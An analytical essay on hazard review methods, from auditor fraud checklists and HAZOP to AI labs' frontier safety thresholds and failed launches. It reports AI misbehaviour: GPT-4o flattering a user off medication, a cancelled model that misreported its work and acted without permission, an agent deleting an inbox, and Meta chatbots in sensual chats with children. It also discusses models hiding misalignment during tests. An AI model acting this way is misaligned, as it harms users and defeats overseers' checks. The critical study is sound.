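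The table is also more favorable to the questionnaire than Wood's conclusion is. When all the facts were relevant, auditors with the questionnaire were more worried about the high-risk company than those without it, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. They also told the two companies apart better, rating them 1.4 points apart, compared with 0.5 for the other auditors. With irrelevant facts added, the gaps were 1.7 and 1.2. So the irrelevant facts made the questionnaire's users less worried in general, but they were still good at picking out the riskier company. The general drop in worry would matter a lot if a firm investigated every client with a rating above 6.8, and much less if it investigated the highest-rated tenth.

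Wood suggests letting the form calculate the initial rating from the auditor's answers, so that details like the lost holiday couldn't affect it.

The items on the list also matter. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* reports an experiment with 89 auditors. Some used the standard "fraud triangle", which covers a person's incentive, opportunity and attitude. Those who used a version with a fourth factor, whether the person had the skills to carry out a fraud, gave higher risk ratings. Higher ratings are safer if the company is fraudulent, but they don't show that the auditors had become better at recognising fraudulent companies.

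### Asking what management wants

A different kind of prompt did help auditors find the fraud. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification* (2008), Simon gave 85 auditors a case that came from a real fraud. Everyone saw the same financial ratios and the same list of warning signs, each marked as present or absent. Before naming ways the managers might be cheating, about half of the auditors had to note which ratios had surprised them, write down up to three goals that could tempt the managers to commit fraud, and match the warning signs and ratios to each goal.

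For example, an auditor might notice that a company has raised many customers' credit limits without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. On its own this is merely odd, but if the managers badly want to report another year of rising profits, they may be recording sales to customers who will never pay.

| | With the prompts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fraud risks named | 2.26 | 1.61 |
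| All fraud risks named | 4.05 | 3.91 |
| Share that were relevant | 52% | 40% |
| Minutes spent on the case | 46 | 36 |

A risk was "relevant" if it related to the fraud that had actually happened. The total number of risks hardly changed, so the prompts didn't simply make people write longer lists. The prompts also made people spend ten more minutes on the case, which could account for some of the benefit. But another task Simon gave some auditors, writing down what they expected the ratios to be before seeing them, did not help.

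The auditors who named more relevant risks then proposed more of the audit procedures that could have exposed the fraud. Their overall ratings of fraud risk did not predict how many they proposed. Naming specific risks may help a review team in the same way. If the team reports that the chatbot might reveal one person's plans to another on a shared tablet, testers can try to reproduce that, but they won't know where to begin if the report only rates privacy risk as high.

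Developers' goals can help reviewers find hazards, even though developers are not usually hiding a crime. A reviewer could ask, "If this team cared only about raising daily use, which parts of the update would it be proudest of?" For the companion chatbot, the answer might be the warm greeting that mentions yesterday's conversation, and the reviewer would soon ask who hears it.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers use a more thorough procedure called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the design of a plant one section at a time, combining properties such as flow or temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "reverse flow", the engineers ask what could send liquid backwards through the pipe, what would happen next and what would prevent it.

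An ordinary checklist contains hazards that someone already knows about. Guide words contain no hazards at all. They generate combinations, including some that nobody on the team would have raised, and people then have to decide which of them could really happen. Here is how a review team might apply them to one function of the companion chatbot, "reminds the user of an earlier conversation":

| Guide word | What it could mean | Possible hazard |
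|---|---|---|
| No | The chatbot has forgotten something important. | It suggests a peanut sauce to someone who mentioned an allergy last week. |
| More | It brings up more than the user wants. | It asks about the baby a month after a miscarriage. |
| Reverse | It recalls the opposite of what the user said. | It congratulates a recovering alcoholic on starting to drink again. |
| Other than | It reminds someone other than the user. | It asks the husband about the flat. |

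Using the last row, a team can find the shared tablet problem without having heard of such a case. But the method is slow. Seven guide words and 40 functions make 280 combinations to discuss, most of them silly. The method also depends on how the team describes the system. If nobody lists "reminds the user" as a function, the team won't apply the guide words to it.

The inspection experiments give HAZOP only indirect support. Like HAZOP, directed scenarios replace a general question with a procedure, but each scenario leads a reviewer towards a known class of fault, while guide words are supposed to work for any class. A HAZOP team also usually discusses each combination together, whereas reviewers in Porter and Votta's experiments looked for faults alone and then met to collect them, so the useless meetings in those experiments are not a fair comparison.

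### Open questions for AI researchers

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked researchers an almost completely open question. It required every paper to include a statement about the work's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Some authors described particular harms to particular people, while others stayed very general or wrote that the question did not apply to theoretical work.

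In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, partly to give authors clearer guidance. The checklist included an item on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, along with items on matters such as data and reproducibility. It made the request easier to understand but did not help anyone think of a harm, so authors who had thought of none in 2020 could still think of none in 2021 and record that on the checklist.

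Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review also asks an open question, but has a panel read the answers. Researchers seeking funding from certain grant programmes describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them. The panel, made up of academics from several fields, then responds, sometimes more than once, and the researchers can't receive the funding until they complete the process.

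The organisers surveyed researchers after a year of working with an AI grant programme. Everyone who replied was willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few replies, the true figure could be from 37% to 77%. The survey also recorded the opinions of people who had just applied for a grant and did not count the hazards that the panel found or missed.

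But unlike a blank box, a panel lets someone from another field reply when a researcher writes "none foreseen". Stanford's panel most often raised harms to minorities, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and groups missing from the data. Since these concerns kept coming up, the university could now put them on a checklist and leave the panel more time for unusual ones.

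### Tools for imagining harm

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several software tools that give developers examples to start from. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failure could harm different groups of people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects and summarises reports of undesirable consequences of technology. While a developer is building a prototype, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's instructions to the model, and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit.

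A collection of past incidents can reveal hazards that have hurt people elsewhere but are missing from a company's own list. It only covers what has already happened, so searching it for similar incidents will be least useful for a system that can do something no earlier system could.

Examples may also narrow what people look for. *WeAudit* (2025) describes early sessions in which ordinary users tested generative AI for harmful outputs. Most of them didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, although one person made insightful comments after working their hobbies into the prompts. One person the researchers consulted worried that too much guidance would stop users from coming up with their own ideas. A simple remedy for both problems is to ask reviewers what their own experience suggests before showing them the examples.

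It is hard to measure whether such tools work. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), 45 people wrote about the possible benefits and harms of AI systems, some of them after story-based discussions with simulated experts. Two coders sorted the harms into types, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If coders can't reliably agree on the type of harm, a tool that raises the number of types from five to six may not have changed much.

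The number of harms a review lists can also mislead, because a language model could add 50 plausible ones in a few seconds. Simon's auditors named about four risks each with or without the prompts, and Simon could detect the prompts' benefit only by knowing what the managers had really done. Researchers can make a similar check in AI reviews. In the *AI LEGO* (2025) experiment, product managers and designers looked for harms in a developer's plan until they ran out of ideas. The scenarios were adapted from real incidents, so a researcher could check whether people found the harm that actually occurred as well as count the harms they listed. This check would still miss a harm that was just as likely but happened not to occur.

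*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) raises the suspicion that many of these tools work best for developers who already care about responsible AI (RAI). People who volunteer to test an ethics tool are probably more interested in ethics than colleagues who are required to use it. The earlier evaluations did not control for this, so their results may overstate how well a mandatory form would work.

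### Choosing the question

A good review question names a kind of harm, is assigned to one person and gives that person a task. The evidence for these features is uneven, because the directed scenarios had all three and the experiments never tested them separately.

Naming the harm has the best support, because the instruction was almost the only thing that changed in the experiment on security faults. Simon's auditors show that a procedure can help when everyone already has the same list. Giving each question to one person has less support. It makes sense mathematically and removes the excuse that somebody else will check, but teams using perspectives didn't reliably beat teams whose members all had the same good checklist.

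For the shared tablet, the weakest question would be to ask the whole room, "Are there any privacy concerns?" It would be better to ask a single reviewer: "List five things that the chatbot might remember about a user. For each, name someone in the same home who shouldn't learn it, then try to make the chatbot tell them." The reviewer might need an afternoon, and the answer would be hard to fake. However, a company's reviewers might have time for only about a dozen such questions, and nobody might be responsible for finding a hazard that those questions don't cover. That is a reason to keep at least one very open question, or one reviewer with no assigned subject.

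A plain list is still the best choice for a fault that people already understand, that looks the same every time and that a reviewer can find in one place. For example, the weakness in the outdated password method had been public knowledge for years, yet 79% of the reviewers without security instructions missed it. Braz and colleagues also cite research on a widely used security checklist, in which outside hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new weakness if the developers had not followed the list. Careful developers may be more likely to use checklists, so the difference can't all be credited to the list.

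A hazard discovered through an open-ended question can also become a fixed question on a list. Reviewers may need imagination or guide words to discover the problem with the tablet, or they may learn of it only after a customer runs into it. They can then add "Can another person using the same device see what the chatbot remembers?" to the list, and the next reviewer will need only a second login and a few minutes to check.

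## How do AI labs' fixed thresholds work, and when does judgment replace them?

AI labs decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous in certain ways. Deciding whether a model has become that dangerous mostly takes judgment. Tests are enough when a model is clearly too weak to help anyone do serious harm. But once a model does well on every test, staff and outside experts have to decide what its scores mean.

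### From a worry to a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set their thresholds by working backwards from a possible disaster. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

In rough outline, a lab sets a threshold for biological weapons because a model might supply practical knowledge that few people have. Someone with a biology degree and bad intentions can look up which pathogens are dangerous, but can't grow and spread one without that knowledge. So the lab describes a model that could supply it, chooses tests of practical knowledge, and decides which protections a model needs if it fits the description.

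OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the "Critical Capability Levels" of earlier versions. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a company that tracks such documents, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad deployment.

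| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| **Dangers covered** | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse, misalignment and automated AI research |
| **What a threshold triggers** | Stronger protection against misuse and theft, depending on the threshold | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A safety case that the company must approve |
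| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

None of the three relies on a test score alone to decide. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both applies the rules and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

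The labs do fix a useful point of comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If a lab compared each model only with the previous one, its models could go from harmless to dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

### One biological threshold, from wording to verdict

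Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The company then has to run classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and control who gets an exemption from them. It also has to guard the model against theft and pay outsiders to look for ways around the protections.

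Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the threshold. The notes in *CB Threat Models* give some of the evidence, including that the model's specific, usable advice saved even experts a lot of time.

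Reaching the threshold didn't ensure that the protections were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were off for contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but it took eleven months to notice the problem.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. In its footnotes, Anthropic specifies that the team has millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates from top programmes, that the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and that "otherwise" means having only the best AI models of 2023.

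In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence from the system card, the document on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a model. Participants had used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Some of the results suggested a very capable model:

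- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it.

Other results suggested that it was far from replacing a specialist:

- No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, and overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

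The threshold's wording doesn't specify how to weigh the time saved against the poor feasibility scores, so someone had to make that judgment. If the next model saves 30 working days and its best report scores 5 for feasibility, two careful people could disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed the verdict.

This resembles structured professional judgment, except that nobody can check the Mythos 5.2 verdict against outcomes unless someone tries to build a weapon. Researchers could compare HCR-20 ratings with what patients later did.

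Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, since the improvement was modest and the chance that it pushed the model past the threshold seems small. But he calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That doubt seems justified. If a plan needs ten steps and a model gets nine of them right, experts will rate the plan unworkable, but a user who fixes the tenth step could make it work even though the model has hardly changed.

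### When a model passes every test

A test saturates when models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem for thresholds because most tests of dangerous abilities are easier than the real tasks. A model that fails such a test surely can't do the real task, but passing doesn't show that it can.

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The threshold then in force was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The system card reported that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests and that the verdict rested mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that three months of work on the tools around the model would enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 used similar evidence; none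 of 18 employees believed that model had crossed the threshold.

These employees used the models heavily and knew the work, so their opinions are worth having. But there were only 16 of them. Even if one in six of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The employees also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Like the experts in the forensic studies, they may have been confident without being accurate.

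Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy updates that showing a model had not crossed the threshold now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed to make a written case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic didn't rely only on the survey for Opus 4.6 and published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

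When a test stops being informative, a lab can treat the threshold as crossed or ask people whether it is. Anthropic treated the biology threshold as crossed for Opus 4, but asked people whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold. In 2026 OpenAI treated its threshold for Critical ability in cybersecurity as crossed after concluding from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" that ability. A framework could require labs to treat any threshold as crossed when they can't rule out the ability. People would still have to judge whether the tests ruled it out, but their doubts would lead to more protection.

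Experts can also argue for more caution than the test results require, so returning to expert opinion doesn't always loosen the standard. But the same kind of opinion can support either decision, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision was based on expert judgment or on the need to meet a launch date.

### What counts as doubling?

A threshold can contain a number and still be vague. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work.

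In the policy's example of what "twice" means, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) gain. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, commenting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down enough to keep progress at its old pace. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that the two effects might keep cancelling out. That argument is reasonable, but it means AI could take over much of the research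 without triggering the threshold.

Disagreement continued under the new wording. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's assessment on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

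Four days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the investor filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models. Mowshowitz objected to the system card's verdict.

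The wording matters because Anthropic must get a full outside review if a Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers, leaves out important information and covers a model that crosses this threshold. It isn't obvious whether a finding about future models triggers that requirement.

### Judging misalignment without a test

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, describes a system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if it tried. There is no score that a model must stay below. Instead, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being noticed, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The company concluded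 that the risk of catastrophe was low, up from "very low" in February.

A misaligned model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so good results are weak evidence that a model is aligned. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks that companies report.

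In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

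So the reviewers accepted the verdict but not much of the argument for it. Their own reason for accepting it will weaken as models become more capable. If the next model could carry out serious sabotage, Anthropic would have to show that it won't, and the reviewers found that part of the case inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic did redact METR's separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons.

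### How firm are the commitments?

Anthropic's policy has relied less on fixed rules since 2023. The first version listed specific controls for each safety level and relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped the requirement to choose tests in advance and asked instead for a convincing case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

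Anthropic's experience in the first year partly supports this. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months, and once finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't rush. The delay did no obvious harm, but doubling the time allowed after a missed deadline makes the next delay harder for outsiders to notice.

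Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that they were sufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and stopped promising to follow those recommendations even if other developers did not. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

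Some firm promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information.

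*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions help, but if several labs adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

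*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously defends the 2026 rewrite. GovAI argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. Whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Cotra is more worried about what replaces the commitments. Companies seldom make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

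Google DeepMind has faced similar criticism, although the latest revision of its framework added further "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas and a stricter security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### Why commit in advance?

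The best argument for a threshold is that executives can set it before a model exists, when they can decide calmly what would make it too dangerous to release without protection. Once the company has spent heavily on the model and a competitor is about to launch, the same executives will find it easier to believe that the evidence is inconclusive. A written threshold doesn't remove that pressure, but they would have to argue against something they wrote earlier.

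A fixed threshold also gives other people something to check. Mowshowitz could disagree with Anthropic about automated research because the company had published its definition of doubling. Under Anthropic's current policy, at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

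Some of these frameworks commit a company to more than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds that eight include conditions for halting development and seven cover capability elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it during tests. Without elicitation, a low score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

The main argument against thresholds is that they look more exact than they are. "Double the rate of progress" sounds like a measurement, yet Anthropic needed two revisions to explain it and still called its verdict uncertain. Readers may also assume that "below the threshold" reports a precise measurement, but the evidence in the biology case was a set of expert estimates and a decision about how to weigh them.

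However, an openly subjective review has the same uncertainty and gives outsiders less to dispute. A vague threshold is still useful if the company publishes the evidence and names the people who made the decision, but it does more harm than good if executives use the word "threshold" to avoid explaining their decision.

### Hazards outside the list

Thresholds don't protect against dangers that nobody chose to include. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for companion chatbots that make lonely people dependent on them, or for flattery like that in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. The labs designed the frameworks to cover only the most severe harms. Other teams are supposed to handle the rest, but they may not have the power to stop a launch.

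Labs can also disagree about which risks belong on the list. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the framework's first version had covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The evidence about persuasion is unlikely to have changed much in that time, so the difference probably reflects how each company defines severe harm.

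The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) tries to combine an open search with fixed criteria. It is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that their models comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable ones. A company that signs it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for large-scale risks that its model could pose, for example to public health or fundamental rights. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
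2. It defines what level of each risk it will accept. For the four compulsory risks it does this with measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
3. It tests the model and estimates the risks.
4. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

Under this procedure, a company can't drop manipulation just because its own definition of severe harm leaves it out. A new danger can also get onto the list before the next revision of a framework. The Code therefore deals with hazards nobody had written down better than a list of thresholds alone, provided that the people doing the first step look hard for them.

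But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, so two companies could follow the same steps and accept very different risks. The criteria are also least fixed for new hazards, which the open search is most useful for finding. If staff discover one a month before launch, they will have to decide how much of it is acceptable when they already know the model, the launch date and perhaps the first test results.

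## What do failed AI launches and tests show about each approach?

Failed launches and tests show how each approach can go wrong, but not how often it does. In three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' unease because its metrics looked good, Meta approved a harmful written rule, and Anthropic assumed a condition was true without checking.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

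*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the next version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, and the company kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, then tried these on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

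HH also had to pass an open-ended check. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI had good scores and happy users, but its team was worried. The company later wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. When someone jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the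 user for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

OpenAI's deployment tests may all have been accurate, but none of them measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had no fixed criterion for sycophancy, even though its own guidelines for its models prohibited it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

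The user trial was also weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. That training probably made the model more agreeable and would be expected to raise its ratings, so the good result was not much of an independent check.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if all seven had very bad experiences, their ratings would barely change the average, and some might have liked the flattery.

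OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about what the testers noticed. According to the company, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The employees who spoke to the Times say a team had identified the problem and was discussing it. If they are right, the testers had a specific objection, not just a vague feeling, and the main lesson is that the company should have listened to it.

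The rollback was also questionable, because OpenAI again gave more weight to measurable improvements than to a problem that was hard to measure. It went back to a version from March, called GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the last couple of updates had been "too sycophant-y and annoying".

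The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The cases don't prove that GG was responsible either, since people who are already in crisis also talk to chatbots.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" when user trials looked good, so these problems can stop a release even if nobody has measured them well.

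In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In early 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches directly, so the cancellation looks like a real change.

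The cancellation is weaker evidence about the second promise. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so OpenAI had measurements to justify its decision, while the team that disliked HH had mainly its own impressions. Researchers raised the concerns about Astra during internal testing, but it isn't clear whether someone first felt uneasy and then looked for a way to measure the problem.

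Astra was also an easier model to reject than HH. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, calls it a faulty product and mentions an AI agent that deleted a researcher's whole inbox without permission. Customers hate that kind of behavior, so OpenAI had both safety and sales reasons to hold the model back. With HH, safety was a reason to reject the model, but sales were a reason to release it because the users in the trial liked it.

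OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model's development specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. But cyberattacks were already among the severe risks OpenAI tested for, so the pause doesn't show that the company would act on a hazard it couldn't yet measure.

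The company did start testing for sycophancy as part of its launch process. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. However, in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. HH had looked good partly because users returned often.

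Better evidence would be a launch with excellent scores that OpenAI stopped because experienced testers disliked the model. No such case seems to be public. One may have happened privately, but Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes. OpenAI also had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases.

### A written rule that permitted the harm

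Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. Reuters obtained the document, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). One rule permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

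Someone using these standards had to decide whether a reply was allowed, and the standards defined what was allowed in great detail. For example, if a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the standards suggested producing an image of her holding an enormous fish instead.

A contractor who correctly applied the rule about children would have accepted a chatbot's romantic message to a 13-year-old every time, because the rule itself was wrong. An open question, such as "How would you explain this reply to the child's parents?", would probably have led most contractors to a better answer.

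However, people had used their judgment to approve the rule. Meta said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. If so, several departments either overlooked them or saw them and didn't object. The document was 200 pages long and had several approvals, so each department may have assumed that another had read the pages about children.

Meta also had warnings before Reuters asked about the document in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. US senator Edward Markey wrote in a letter to Meta that the company purportedly bans children from its platforms. But one of the document's examples concerned an eight-year-old, so whoever wrote it expected that young children might use the chatbots anyway.

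Some of Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots before the company released them. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which became public through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18, and Meta's global head of safety agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

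According to the messages, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and romance between adults and underage characters. But he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a meeting summary. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, and the filing includes no messages from Zuckerberg. The objections concern the product in general, so they don't show that anyone challenged the rule in the standards before it was approved.

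If New Mexico's account is right, clear objections can be overruled as easily as vague ones. The head of child safety policy named, in writing, a specific harm within their area of responsibility. A promise to take testers' feelings more seriously would not have solved this problem.

In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until a new version was ready. This is also a fixed rule, but it is much simpler and doesn't require contractors to decide which romantic messages to a child are acceptable.

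### The internet connection nobody checked

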